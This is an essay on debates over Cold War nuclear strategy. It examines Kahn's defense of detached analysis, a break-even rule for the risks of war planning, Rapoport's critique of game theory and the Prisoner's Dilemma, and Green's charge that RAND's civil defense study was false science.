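Some critics thought it pointless to apply reason to a field in which the decision-makers might be mad. Kahn replied that the superintendent of an insane asylum does not dismiss the engineer and let an inmate design the safety system. He has the engineer allow for irrational behaviour. But the engineer keeps control of the system once he has built it, whereas in a nuclear crisis the leaders whose irrationality the strategist has allowed for also decide whether to follow his plan.

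Kahn complained that his critics rarely attacked his methods, and only halfheartedly when they did. He would have preferred them to focus on the oversimplified models and doubtful assumptions, which he admitted could mislead analysts. Peierls had focused on these a year earlier.

### The surgeon's detachment

Kahn also used the comparison with surgery in the essay to argue that strategists should be allowed some detachment. Nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's wife and children during an operation, he noted, and surgical textbooks don't have captions such as "A particularly deplorable tumor". He wrote that strategists would ideally have "disciplined empathy", but that the mind recoils from probing these problems deeply while remaining conscious at all times of the human tragedy. John Garnett, a British academic who taught strategy, similarly pointed out in *Strategic Studies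 and Its Assumptions* (1975) that nobody takes doctors who study malignant tumours to be in favour of cancer.

Both men are right that describing something neutrally doesn't mean endorsing it. Kahn is also right that distress can interfere with difficult work. Adding expressions of horror such as "heaven forbid" to a casualty estimate does not make the estimate more accurate or the deaths less terrible.

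But surgery differs from nuclear strategy in three important ways. A surgeon operates for the benefit of a patient who has usually agreed to it, whereas a nuclear war plan also covers millions of people in the enemy's country who have not. Strategists also couldn't learn from results as surgeons do, because none of them had ever seen the kind of war he was describing. Finally, a surgical textbook doesn't change how a tumour behaves, but Soviet officials could read Kahn and might behave differently if they concluded that Americans expected to survive a war.

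Surgeons are not always detached. Before an operation, a surgeon has to help the patient decide whether to have it, and it would be wrong not to mention the pain then. Kahn defended dispassionate language "at least so far as technical discussions and research are concerned", which are comparable to the operation itself. But he wrote *On Thermonuclear War* partly to persuade the public, and a citizen reading it was more like a patient deciding on treatment than a student learning surgery.

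### Leaving it to the government

Kahn says little about why governments shouldn't keep the subject to themselves. He mentions that people outside official channels may have useful ideas. He also warns that if critics call every attempt at detachment callous, specialists will retreat into private discussion, and laymen will become more naive and more easily outraged.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes a better argument in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (1997). Without civilian experts, he says, either ignorant civilians will make decisions about military force or soldiers will make them alone. He was building on Bernard Brodie, who complained in 1949 that officers were preoccupied with tactics and technology and that military hierarchy discouraged hard thinking. Officers also have careers to protect. Betts cites Andrew Krepinevich, who harshly criticized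 the Army's doctrine in Vietnam and retired as a lieutenant colonel. Most officers who want to challenge their service, Betts says, wait until they have left it.

This is a strong case for involving civilians, but a government could hire them and classify everything they wrote, so publication needs further justification.

### The democratic argument

One critic argued against publication by telling Kahn a story about a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The critic said that the parent would decide on the spur of the moment, that agonising beforehand would make no difference, and that agonising in front of the children would be particularly bad. Kahn granted that this might be true of the parent, but said that a nation's choices depend heavily on its intellectual and physical preparations. He could have added that a parent who thinks about fires in advance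 may install a second staircase, so that the choice never arises. The public are also the children in this story, though American adults could vote for the people who would make the decision.

People also worried that public discussion might reveal too much to the Soviet Union or weaken American resolve, and some found it distasteful. Kahn said he was not certain these objections were wrong, but he thought they were if Americans expected to take a rational part in decisions vital to their existence.

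His argument, with Betts's help, goes roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons exist, and the government will not give them up soon.
2. While it has them, officials will plan how to use them, whatever anybody publishes.
3. Secret plans escape outside criticism, so serious mistakes in them are more likely to survive.
4. In a democracy the public should decide, directly or indirectly, which risks to run, and it will decide better if it is informed.
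5. The public therefore needs open analysis of nuclear war.

The claims that nuclear weapons would stay and that officials would plan for their use were plainly true in 1962. The government had already completed a secret war plan in 1960. Officials would have had some plan whatever anybody published, but published work could still change what was in it. If officials adopt an option that a writer has published, the writer has helped shape the plan, not just revealed what the government was doing anyway.

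Peierls's review is good evidence that openness exposes mistakes. He found the weakness in Kahn's casualty estimates because he could buy the book and read page 92. If Kahn had given the same estimates only in a secret Air Force briefing, a physicist writing for a London magazine could not have objected. This part of the argument holds even if Kahn was wrong, and if anything, publishing matters more when strategists are wrong more often.

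Outsiders may not have been able to learn enough to criticise the real plans. Kahn thought that unclassified sources often approximated the secret data reasonably well, and that the public could debate many of the hardest questions about as well without the secrets. But just before this, he asked how anyone could say whether nuclear tests were worth their political disadvantages without knowing their military advantages.

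Later research undercut his optimism. Betts reports that scholars who studied declassified documents and interviewed people found that much of what civilians believed about nuclear targeting did not match the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan from the early 1960s. Mainstream theorists had rejected counterforce as destabilising, and political leaders had rejected it in their speeches, but the military had never abandoned it. So for years much of the public debate was about a policy the United States did not have. That supports the complaint about secrecy, but it also means that strategists' books were a poor substitute for government disclosure.

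Kahn quoted the saying that in a democracy laymen must settle the matter when experts disagree. This works only if the public can hear experts who disagree. The Air Force paid for RAND, and an analyst who opposed the whole enterprise would not have fit in well there. But Betts notes that the Mershon Center at Ohio State University funded critics such as Green as well as mainstream research.

The democratic argument persuasively defends the right to publish such books and the value of having them to argue with. It doesn't show that any particular book will leave its readers better informed or make officials who read it more cautious.

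### Bull and Betts on the strategists

By the late 1960s, civilian strategists were a recognised profession with a bad reputation in many universities. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968), an Australian scholar of international relations who knew the strategists' work well, observed that critics questioned the validity of the strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and even their integrity. He thought some of these attacks were too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but that others raised "issues of real importance".

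In a passage that Garnett quotes, Bull judged strategists "neither any less nor any more sensitive to moral considerations" than other intelligent and educated Westerners. He called war evil and thought any acquiescence in it to some degree degrading. His judgement of the strategists is believable, but it does not settle much, because a critic might want more than average moral sensitivity from people who plan for millions of deaths. Kind and conscientious people can also make a catastrophe seem ordinary, so the normalization thesis does not require wicked authors.

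Bull conceded more to the critics on methods. He wrote that much strategic argument assumes the rational behaviour of a "strategic man", who turns out to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". This assumption is a serious weakness, because bargaining on the escalation ladder works only if frightened leaders read each other's signals about as well as this professor would.

Betts quotes Bull's prediction that people would never agree about the worth of strategists as they do about that of students of medicine, architecture or economics, because they disagree about what the state should do with its military force. This is another problem for the comparison with surgery, where the patient and the surgeon normally want the same thing. Bull nevertheless concluded, and Garnett agrees, that the civilian strategists had sometimes made errors but had "served us well".

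Garnett also defended the strategists in a way that is hard to reconcile with this verdict. He said that strategic analysis, like philosophy, leaves the world as it is, and that describing the rules of golf does not mean playing a round. If that were true, the strategists could not have made war more or less likely, and so could hardly have served anybody well. Garnett himself described strategists as government advisers, who usually hope to influence what governments do.

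Three decades after Bull, Betts argued that American strategic research was mainly about how to avoid war. He called most of it "profoundly conservative", meaning that it valued stability, and said that few academic works proposed using force to change the status quo. He also admitted that strategists had overreached in their enthusiasm for science. They had given most of their attention to the least likely kind of war and were slow to study the kind that the United States then fought in Vietnam. Even Brodie, who had wanted strategy to become more like economics, was appalled in the 1960s by how little diplomatic and military history the economists knew.

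Betts also describes a contradiction the theorists never resolved. To keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, a nuclear first strike had to be suicidal and therefore unthinkable. But NATO believed its ordinary forces were too weak to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so it relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first, and for that purpose first use "must not be unthinkable". Western defence policy therefore depended on nuclear war being thinkable, at least in the sense that it was possible and could be planned.

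Later work on conventional defence helps the strategists' case. From the late 1970s, a new generation of analysts examined in detail whether NATO could defend itself without nuclear weapons. Betts attributes this shift entirely to the impasse in nuclear strategy. Close study of how a nuclear war might start had led scholars, after a couple of decades, to look for ways to rely less on the threat of one.

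He ends by treating the study of war as a kind of insurance. If war becomes obsolete, the wasted intellectual effort will have been a small loss, and if it does not, people may be glad of the knowledge. This is convincing as long as wasted effort is the only possible harm, but the critics of nuclear strategy believed that studying nuclear war also made it more likely.

### A break-even rule

Suppose the critics and the strategists are both partly right, and planning for nuclear war makes it less deadly but more likely. Whether planning is worthwhile then depends on the size of the two effects. In the illustration below, which uses invented numbers, the chance of a nuclear war without planning is 1 percent a year, and a war would kill 100 million people. Planning cuts the deaths to 40 million but may also change the chance of war. Expected deaths per year are the yearly probability of war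 multiplied by the number of deaths in a war.

| Case | Yearly probability | Deaths in a war | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 1% | 100 million | 1.0 million |
| Planning makes war less likely | 0.5% | 40 million | 0.2 million |
| Planning leaves the probability alone | 1% | 40 million | 0.4 million |
| Planning doubles the probability | 2% | 40 million | 0.8 million |
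| Break-even | 2.5% | 40 million | 1.0 million |
| Planning triples the probability | 3% | 40 million | 1.2 million |

In the last row, planning saves 60 million people if a war comes but still does more harm than good. If *p* and *D* are the probability of war and the resulting deaths without planning, and *p′* and *D′* are the same quantities with it, planning raises expected deaths when *p′* × *D′* > *p* × *D*, or equivalently when *p′*/*p* > *D*/*D′*. This happens when the probability of war rises by a larger factor than the deaths fall. Here deaths fall by a factor of 2.5, so planning raises expected deaths if it makes war more than 2.5 times as likely.

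Under the rule, a critic cannot establish net harm just by showing that planning makes war somewhat more likely, nor can a strategist establish net good just by showing that shelters would save millions. The rule uses only the factors by which the probability of war and the death toll change, so nobody has to know whether the original chance of war was 1 percent or one in a thousand. However, it treats 100 million deaths as exactly 2.5 times as bad as 40 million. Someone who thinks that a country could recover from the smaller loss but not the larger would accept a greater rise in probability than the rule allows.

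Nobody knows either factor. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and when Kahn published his essay in 1962 the two countries had gone about 13 years without a nuclear war. The probability of that would have been about 88 percent if the chance of war was 1 percent a year, and about 67 percent if it was 3 percent a year, so the peace was consistent with both figures. Even a much longer peace would be little evidence of the effect of planning, because there is no second Cold War without planning to compare it with.

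The fall in damage is no easier to estimate, because it depends on the same assumptions that Peierls disputed. The two factors may also be connected, because leaders may be more willing to risk a war the more firmly they believe that planning would limit the deaths. If that belief is wrong, planning could make war more likely without saving any lives.

The rule needs some care when applied to public writing. If officials would have planned in secret anyway, as the democratic argument assumes, then a strategist who publishes deserves neither credit for all the lives that planning might save nor blame for all the danger it might add. He is responsible for the difference publication makes, for instance when a reviewer finds a mistake in his casualty estimates or a reader in Moscow decides that the Americans are getting ready to fight.

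## Rapoport's argument that strategic reasoning shuts out conscience

Anatol Rapoport (1911–2007) attacked Kahn's methods, something Kahn complained his critics seldom did. Rapoport was hard to dismiss because he knew the relevant mathematics better than nearly all the strategists. He taught game theory, ran experiments with it and wrote textbooks on it.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in a 1944 book. In its early years, RAND put a great deal of work into the theory and tried to apply it to many kinds of military problems. Rapoport knew the theory well enough that strategists could hardly dismiss his objections, as they could a clergyman's, by saying he hadn't understood their calculations.

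Rapoport came to America from Russia as a boy and trained as a concert pianist before he took up mathematics. He knew some of the people he was criticising. Tomas Rangil (2006) describes an "anomalous group" of scholars who studied conflict in the 1950s. It included Rapoport and Thomas Schelling, an economist whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) brought the language of game theory into writing about deterrence.

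### Fights, games and debates

In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Rapoport sorted conflicts into three kinds. In a fight, each side wants to hurt the other or drive it away. In a game, each side tries to outwit an opponent who plays by the same rules. In a debate, each side tries to change what the other believes. Someone who treats the Cold War as a game will look for better moves against the Soviet Union, but not for ways to change what Soviet leaders want. In part of the book, Rapoport tried to describe American and Soviet convictions fairly, and he argued that the two systems could tolerate each other.

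Rapoport was modest about what game theory could do. A 1970 essay on his work in The New York Review of Books found only occasional results of practical use, such as a calculation that an American president has most power when his party holds about 55 percent of Congress. In a later textbook, Rapoport wrote of the theory's "severe and, in our opinion, insuperable limitations" as a guide to rational decisions in conflicts. He thought it was useful, as psychology is, for giving people insight into what they are doing. His 1962 Scientific American article, *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory*, similarly told a popular audience that the theory can't solve human conflicts but can teach people what solving them would require.

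### The argument of *Strategy and Conscience*

Rapoport's argument in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) starts from what an analyst has to assume before he can calculate anything. The analyst assumes that two sides have conflicting interests, and that each understands the situation fully, makes the best move available, and cares only about its own result. So he takes the opponent's hostility as given and doesn't ask whether it might change.

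Next, the strategist must put a number on how bad each outcome is, so that he can compare a small chance of a terrible one with a large chance of a mild one. He has to measure loyalty, prestige and human lives on the same scale. The numbers look exact even when the judgements behind them were vague.

Rapoport also accused the strategists of choosing the wrong kind of game, a zero-sum one. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money. An all-out war for survival may be roughly zero-sum, but peacetime relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were not, because both would lose from a war and could gain from trade or a test ban.

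Once the players, the numbers and the game are set, the analyst can calculate which move is best, but he never asks whether anyone should be considering these moves at all. Rapoport remarked that nobody can go on playing chess after noticing that the pieces are living souls, and that the white and black pieces have more in common with each other than with the players. He concluded that a "rationality" that ignores what people feel about killing other people is badly flawed.

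A game theorist can answer that the theory doesn't prescribe values, so a player with a conscience can account for it in the numbers he assigns to outcomes. Morton Davis, who wrote a popular introduction to game theory, took this view, saying that players "already have their own" moral principles and want only a strategy that suits their purpose.

The answer works up to a point, because the mathematics allows a president to give nuclear war as low a value as he thinks right. Suppose he values holding Berlin at 20 and a nuclear war at −10,000, and is considering a threat that would hold the city but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of war. The expected loss from war is 10, which is less than the 20 he would gain, so the threat looks worthwhile. If a more scrupulous president values the war at −30,000, the expected loss is 30 and he should not make the threat.

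Some people think that killing millions of civilians is wrong whatever the gain, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of value can't represent that view. If they assign the killing any finite value, however low, a large enough gain or a small enough risk will make going ahead the better choice in the calculation. If they assign it minus infinity, every policy with any chance of ending in nuclear war becomes infinitely bad, probably including disarmament, and the analyst can't rank those policies.

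Strategists could reply that hardly anyone thinks this way about risks. People drive to work, although they might kill a child on the way. An absolute rule makes more sense when it applies to acts, such as deliberately bombing a city, and an analyst can follow such a rule by removing the act from his list of options before he starts calculating. This saves the theory but concedes much of what Rapoport wanted, because people then have to apply their conscience when they decide which options to list. Kahn tried to list as many options as possible in his escalation ladder.

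### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In his other argument, Rapoport accepts reasoning from self-interest and numbers, but uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that it can still lead to a bad result. The name comes from a story in which the police hold two prisoners separately and can convict neither unless at least one confesses. If only one confesses, he goes free with a reward and the other gets an especially heavy sentence.

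In this version, two countries must each decide whether to hold back or arm, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| A arms | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Country A reasons that if B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming, so it should arm. If B arms, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by arming, so again it should arm. Arming is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. B's position is identical, so B arms too. Both end up with −1, when they could both have had 1 by holding back.

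Neither country has made a mistake, and a better analyst would give each the same advice. Rapoport concluded that a policy can be "rational" in this sense without being sensible, because two governments can each follow an impeccable argument to a result that both dislike.

The table doesn't justify A holding back alone, though, because if B arms, A gets −2, the worst result. Rapoport found the same problem in experiments where pairs of students played the game for money, up to 300 times in a row and without talking to each other. Some players kept cooperating while their partners kept taking advantage of them. These "martyrs" failed to win their partners over about two and a half times as often as they succeeded.

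Other results were more encouraging. By the end of 300 rounds, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into steady cooperation. Pairs of women cooperated less, for reasons that were unclear. Repetition helps because a player who cheats today can expect retaliation later. Suppose each round has a chance *w* of being followed by another, and each country holds back until the other arms, then arms for good. Holding back brings an expected total of 1/(1 − *w*), and arming at once brings 2 − *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *w* is one third or more.

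This is encouraging for arms control, where governments face the same problem year after year, but much less so for a surprise nuclear attack, after which there may be no next round.

### Von Neumann's advice

Field (2014) writes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that von Neumann thought the nuclear standoff was a Prisoner's Dilemma. He reasoned that if attacking first offered some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or will to retaliate, attacking was the dominant choice, and he held that the United States should attack immediately. The advice barely depended on who was stronger. A stronger country should strike to finish off its enemy, and a weaker one should strike before it lost its weapons.

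Supporters of such an attack held important positions in Washington, but they lost the argument in the late 1940s, throughout the 1950s, and again in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Schelling was on the opposite side from von Neumann and wanted to provide a rationale for deterrence. Field argues that game theory was of little help to Schelling, because deterrence depends on people being less coldly self-interested than the theory usually assumes.

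Rapoport's argument seems too strong, because the strategists could escape the dilemma by changing the payoffs, without anybody becoming kinder. Suppose each side protects its weapons so well that an attacker will always suffer heavy retaliation. The payoff for arming, or in this case attacking, against a country that holds back then falls from 2 to 0. A country that expects restraint from its enemy now does best to hold back as well, since it gets 1 rather than 0. A country that expects an attack still does best to attack, since it gets −1 rather than −2. Peace is now a stable outcome, but so is the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" that worried Kahn. Albert Wohlstetter's work on protecting bombers was a practical attempt to make peace more secure.

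This is an achievement, and a critic who cares about avoiding war should give the strategists credit for it. It also fits Rapoport's claim about method. Von Neumann and the supporters of deterrence could use the same mathematics to defend opposite policies because they put different facts and purposes into it.

Rapoport was right that game theory cannot produce strategic advice by itself, and Schelling, the leading strategist in the field, had already said much the same. In a passage of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that Field quotes, Schelling wrote that an essential part of studying games with mixed motives "is necessarily empirical", and that nobody could derive the principles of good strategy by pure deduction. In his 1980 preface to the book, he wrote that his earlier hopes of turning game theory towards practical applications had been mistaken.

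### "Little or no use of game theory"

The strategists' main reply was that the criticism described something they didn't do. Albert Wohlstetter made this reply most forcefully, in "Sin and Games in America" (1964) and for two decades afterwards. In that essay he argued against the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had organised military research during the Second World War. Blackett thought game theory had done almost nothing but harm, and that if it worked, investors and card players would already be using it.

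In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), Wohlstetter wrote that, "contrary to current legend", he and his colleagues had made "little or no use of game theory" in their studies. He guessed that it played a much bigger part in academic periodicals such as the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. This was a jab at Rapoport, who had helped found that journal.

Wohlstetter's best example was RAND's study of bomber bases, which he defended in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books. Game theory, he wrote, "played no role at all" in the study. In 1951 the Air Force asked how it should base its bombers for the rest of the decade. Most would be B-47 jets, which could fly about 2,100 nautical miles to a target and return, but the targets were 3,000 to 6,000 miles from American bases. The team studied fuel, tankers, radar warning, repairs and enemy defences for two years before issuing a summary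 report. It found that bombers based in the United States, refuelling on the ground overseas, would do the job more cheaply and safely than bombers based permanently abroad. The Strategic Air Command adopted the main recommendation in October 1953.

He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an opponent's experience supports him. Solly Zuckerman, a British scientific adviser who despised the "armchair strategists", replied to the letter that in his years of work on British and NATO nuclear policy he had never heard anyone mention game theory in connection with practical questions. Game theorists also noticed how little mathematics the strategists' books contained. Luce (1961), reviewing *The Strategy of Conflict*, found that Schelling had added very little to the theory and reached his conclusions about war by "a shrewd use of verbal reasoning". Rapoport, who also reviewed the book, told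 readers not to judge it as a contribution to game theory.

Wohlstetter's reply is too sweeping as a description of the whole profession, though. According to *Explaining the Long Peace*, game models "found wide currency" among strategic analysts, and Rapoport's 1964 book was part of a backlash against them that Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, also joined. So the detailed studies for the Air Force seem to have used little game theory, while more general writing about deterrence used its vocabulary freely.

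Rapoport had partly anticipated this reply as well. He wrote that serious game theorists made no grand claims for game theory's military use, and that such claims usually came from the military profession and "its fringes". He complained that strategists borrowed the theory's prestige to make their advice look scientific, at a time when people admired tough-mindedness. A strategist who used the theory's vocabulary without its mathematics would be more open to this complaint. Philip Green made a related charge in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*.

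The other half of the reply is that strategists knew the superpowers had interests in common, which is true of the best of them. Schelling treated complete opposition between two sides as a special case that would hardly arise even in war, and most of his book is about games that mix conflict with common interest. Wohlstetter wrote that governments' aims are "only partially incompatible", and he listed designing inspections for a test ban among the uses of his kind of research. Kahn's thresholds make sense only if both sides want to keep a war limited. Rapoport's charge that strategists saw the Cold War as zero-sum was unfair to all three.

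Losing that charge weakens Rapoport's argument less than it might seem, because a common interest is different from concern for the other side. Two enemies who both want to survive can cooperate, but each can also exploit the other's wish to survive by making threats. Schelling, like Kahn, saw a crisis as a competition in taking risks, which works only because both players fear the same disaster. The 1970 essay on Rapoport made a similar criticism of the Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation in that game is enlightened self-interest, and game theory has no way to describe someone who regrets hurting his opponent. The essayist also pointed out that Rapoport's own proposals for better relations with the Soviet Union owed nothing to game theory. His mathematical expertise gave him special authority on what the theory couldn't prove, but not on what governments should do instead.

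Wohlstetter also denied that his kind of analysis accepted a government's goals without question. He said that good studies often led to revised goals, because the original ones turned out to conflict with others or cost too much. He joked that a sponsor would hardly be pleased with a study that recommended the sponsor's violent overthrow, but said that few goals of American foreign policy were unrealistic enough to require that.

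The bomber study is a good test of this. The second-strike theory grew out of it and changed how the Air Force thought about deterrence, which was an important revision of ends. But the study began with lists of Soviet targets that the bombers had to reach, and it recommended ways to reach them. Rapoport's question, whether anyone should be planning to bomb those places, was outside the assignment. The study used no game theory, which shows that analysts could leave out his question without it.

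Rapoport's fellow specialists answered him too. Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* when it appeared. In 1965 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a review by Donald Brennan, a mathematician at Kahn's Hudson Institute, and Rapoport's reply, *The Sources of Anguish*. Brennan and Rapoport had similar training, so knowing the mathematics evidently did not determine which side a person took.

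### What the habit does to the person

Besides his argument about what game theory can prove, Rapoport claimed that people who get used to strategic reasoning become willing to contemplate things they would otherwise have rejected. He saw in the strategists' writings a deliberate effort at "the rehabilitation of war", which would make war once again a normal event among civilised nations, as it had been for the formal strategists of eighteenth-century Europe. This version of the normalization thesis cannot be supported by payoff tables, and it could be false even if everything he said about game theory is true.

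Rapoport accepted that strategists might have decent feelings in private life. His argument was about what they did at work and what their readers learned from them. In a 1967 review of several strategy books in The New York Review of Books, the reviewer wrote that the strategists had "made certain kinds of war quite thinkable". The reviewer suspected that without their theories of controlled escalation, American officials might not have believed they could fight in Vietnam without seriously risking war with Russia or China, but he cited no official who had reasoned this way.

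Some of the evidence counts against game theory as the cause. In 1947 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff declared that in atomic warfare offence would be "the only general means of defense", a conclusion close to von Neumann's that can be reached without a payoff table. The 1967 reviewer was appalled by a footnote suggesting that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" might have helped to defeat the Viet Cong, but Bernard Brodie, who wrote it, was a political scientist, not a game theorist. Schelling used far more game theory than Brodie, and he used it to argue against a preventive attack.

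Rapoport could answer that the mathematics was only the purest example of a wider habit of treating killing as one option among others. But the more broadly he defines the habit, the harder it is to say who lacks it, since generals, doctors and fire chiefs have always compared options too. People who found the subject unbearable presumably never applied to RAND, so showing that strategic training changes people would require comparing them before and after it, or comparing strategists with similar people in other work. Psychologists can at least test whether technical language dulls moral judgement.

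RAND's archives offer a little direct evidence. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of the political and military games that RAND staff played in the 1950s, supports Rapoport in finding that people there rarely discussed ethics and that their style of argument almost excluded moral language. But it also found that the staff made moral judgements when they acted out a Cold War crisis in person. Many of them had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors, and they still cared about moral questions. The study contrasts these games with the computer-based ones that RAND adopted soon afterwards. That contrast fits a narrower version of Rapoport's worry, in which the setting matters more than the person, and people may hesitate less over a printout than in front of other players.

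## Green's argument that deterrence theory was false science

People may also trust a printout more than they should. Philip Green, an American political scientist, thought the educated public was making that mistake about nuclear strategy as a whole. He accused the strategists of presenting political opinions as scientific results, and he believed this gave those opinions undue influence.

Green's article *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* appeared in the Winter 1964 issue of Dissent. Two years later, in his book *Deadly logic*, Green (1966) argued against deterrence theory, criticizing Kahn, Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and several less famous academics. He wrote that a casual reader of their work would conclude that people opposed nuclear deterrence "out of wilful bias or ignorance or both".

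Green thought that, classified material aside, nothing in deterrence theory was beyond a competent intellectual, at least on the surface. An essay in The New York Review of Books later gave him some historical support. The essayist traced the idea of nuclear deterrence to people like the 46 scientists, economists, sociologists and officials who attended a University of Chicago conference about six weeks after Hiroshima, rather than to military professionals or nuclear strategists.

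### The civil defense study

Green tested his charge on RAND report R-322-RC of July 1958, the study behind Kahn's claims about survival. Wohlstetter had described systems analysis as a way of applying "the method of science" to strategic choices, so it was fair to judge the report by the usual standards of science.

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) deals with shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery. According to its abstract, the researchers started from the belief that non-military defenses, if they worked, might help the country survive an attack and also "increase U.S. freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy. The study led to a policy proposal the same year, when Kahn's *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) called for a government programme costing around $500 million.

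Kahn and his colleagues had to assume the size of an attack, the deaths and genetic damage it would cause, and its effect on the economy before they could calculate anything. Green complained that they had simply picked these assumptions. He observed that a conclusion looks more solid when somebody has calculated it from premises, but that "assumptions are personal opinions too" until somebody gives a reason to believe them. He thought most of the ratios and factors were figments of Kahn's imagination, and he called the estimates of genetic damage "pollyannaish". At various points in Kahn's analysis, a "likely" attack killed anywhere between 2 and 90 million people.

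That is a range from about one American in ninety to one in two. Kahn could hardly have given one number, because his thesis was that the death toll would depend sharply on the attack and on how the country had prepared. Green's objection to the word "likely" was stronger. Kahn could calculate how many people a given attack would kill, but he had no comparable way to calculate which attack the Soviet Union would make.

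Green also called the analysis "non-replicable". A study is replicable if others can follow the same procedure and check whether they get the same result. Green could find no principle behind Kahn's choice of data, so another analyst could have checked Kahn's arithmetic but could not have worked out independently which figures to use. Two honest analysts could therefore start from the same question, choose different figures and reach opposite conclusions about shelters, with no way to tell who was right.

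Later RAND work answered only part of this criticism. Lowry (1966), in *The Postattack Population of the United States*, used a RAND computer model to simulate five attacks, then varied the assumptions about damage to get fifteen outcomes, with deaths ranging from 2 to 62 percent of the population. The range is as wide as Kahn's, but each figure comes from a specific attack and set of assumptions, so someone with the model could reproduce it. That resolves the narrow complaint about replication, but a president still wouldn't know which of the fifteen outcomes to expect, which was the more serious problem.

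### Effects studied one at a time

Green's best evidence was Kahn's own statement that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study". The same page had staggered Peierls in 1961. Green wrote that Kahn's statement was surely the most graphic example of "self-declared inadequacy" in the history of intellectual controversy.

An example with invented numbers shows why the omission matters. Suppose an attack burns 20 percent of the population and gives another 20 percent radiation sickness. If hospitals can cope, a quarter of each group dies. An analyst who studies only burns finds 5 percent dead, and one who studies only radiation also finds 5 percent, for a total of 10 percent. But both groups need the same hospitals. If the hospitals can't cope with both, and half of each group dies, the total is 20 percent. The combined estimate is then half the actual toll, even though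 neither analyst made a mistake about his own subject.

Protective measures cause some of the interactions. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, considered people who had escaped fallout in hastily dug shelters. Two weeks in a cold, damp hole with little food and makeshift toilets would make many of them ill even in peacetime. So a shelter can reduce deaths from radiation but increase deaths from disease, and a study that counts only the first effect will overstate the shelter's benefit.

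Kahn deserves some credit for admitting on page 92 that he left out interactions, but the admission doesn't correct his estimates. Interactions could in principle help as well as harm, for instance if survivors from a ruined city brought useful skills to an undamaged town, but the benefits seem unlikely to offset the harms. Leaving interactions out therefore probably made the estimates too hopeful.

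Green thought that no analyst, however skilled, could predict social and technological change in the "scientific" manner that systems analysis required. Kahn claimed to be studying how civil defense would work in a nuclear war, but no one had ever seen a nuclear war or a civil defense system operating in one.

Green overstated his case when he treated the data as imaginary. According to a later account from the Hoover Institution, Kahn combined government experiments on blast, heat and radiation with data on how well buildings and people withstand them, and showed that civil defense could cut casualties "by orders of magnitude". The physical part of the study therefore had evidence behind it, but there was much less behind its account of survivors' behavior. In March 1963, nearly five years after the RAND report, the Office of Civil Defense was still paying for preliminary work such as Human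 Sciences Research's *An Approach to the Study of Social and Psychological Effects* (1963). Kahn's claim that preparation could preserve "a reasonable semblance" of prewar society depended on both parts of the study, so it could be no more reliable than its account of survivors' behavior.

### Schelling's bargaining experiments

Green had more respect for Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* he called perhaps the most respected treatise in the field. Schelling knew that formal game theory had limits and tried to supplement it with experiments. In one of them, two people each divided $100 into two piles without talking to each other. If their divisions matched, they got the money. If not, they got nothing. People often succeeded because a 50-50 split stands out.

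Schelling thought that enemies might reach tacit agreements in a similar way. Soviet and American leaders might not be able to negotiate during a war, but they could both see that the line between using and not using nuclear weapons stands out, much as an equal split does. Both might therefore stop short of using them. The same reasoning underlies Kahn's thresholds.

Green objected that the players were too much alike. Because they came from one culture, no one could tell whether they had discovered something about conflict in general or whether their minds "had already met in every essential" before they entered the laboratory. If an American and a Soviet general grew up with different ideas of what is obvious, an experiment on Americans reveals little about where the two would stop. Schelling had partly accepted this in his book, writing that the obvious solution may depend on who the parties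 are and what they know about each other.

The stakes were also tiny or imaginary, and a student who may lose $50 is in a different position from a general who has just lost an army. The players had no emotional or ideological quarrel with each other either.

Green then pointed to experiments that had the opposite result. The psychologist Morton Deutsch and his colleague Robert Krauss had created something more like real hostility between their volunteers. In their best-known experiment, two players each ran an imaginary trucking company, and the shortest route for both included the same one-lane road. Pairs in which each player had a gate to block the other did much worse than pairs without gates. Having the means to make threats made it harder for players to agree, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the peace with threats. Green asked why anybody should "believe" Schelling's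 experiments and not Deutsch's.

This doesn't show that Deutsch was right about the Cold War, because most of Green's objections to Schelling apply to Deutsch as well. His players were also volunteers in an American laboratory, working for trivial rewards. But Green needed only the weaker conclusion that small experiments could not settle a question of national policy. Wohlstetter, a leading strategist, more or less agreed. He wrote in 1968 that it was sometimes "rather hard to make the inferential jump" from a small experimental group to large political ones, and he complained that people used such experiments to justify policies without knowing essential facts about the forces involved.

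The historical evidence was better than the laboratory evidence, but it was mixed. The United States had fought a three-year war in Korea without using nuclear weapons, as Schelling's idea of a conspicuous line between nuclear and conventional weapons would suggest. But Green noted that Eisenhower had recently said he had favoured using atomic bombs there if China would not agree to a truce.

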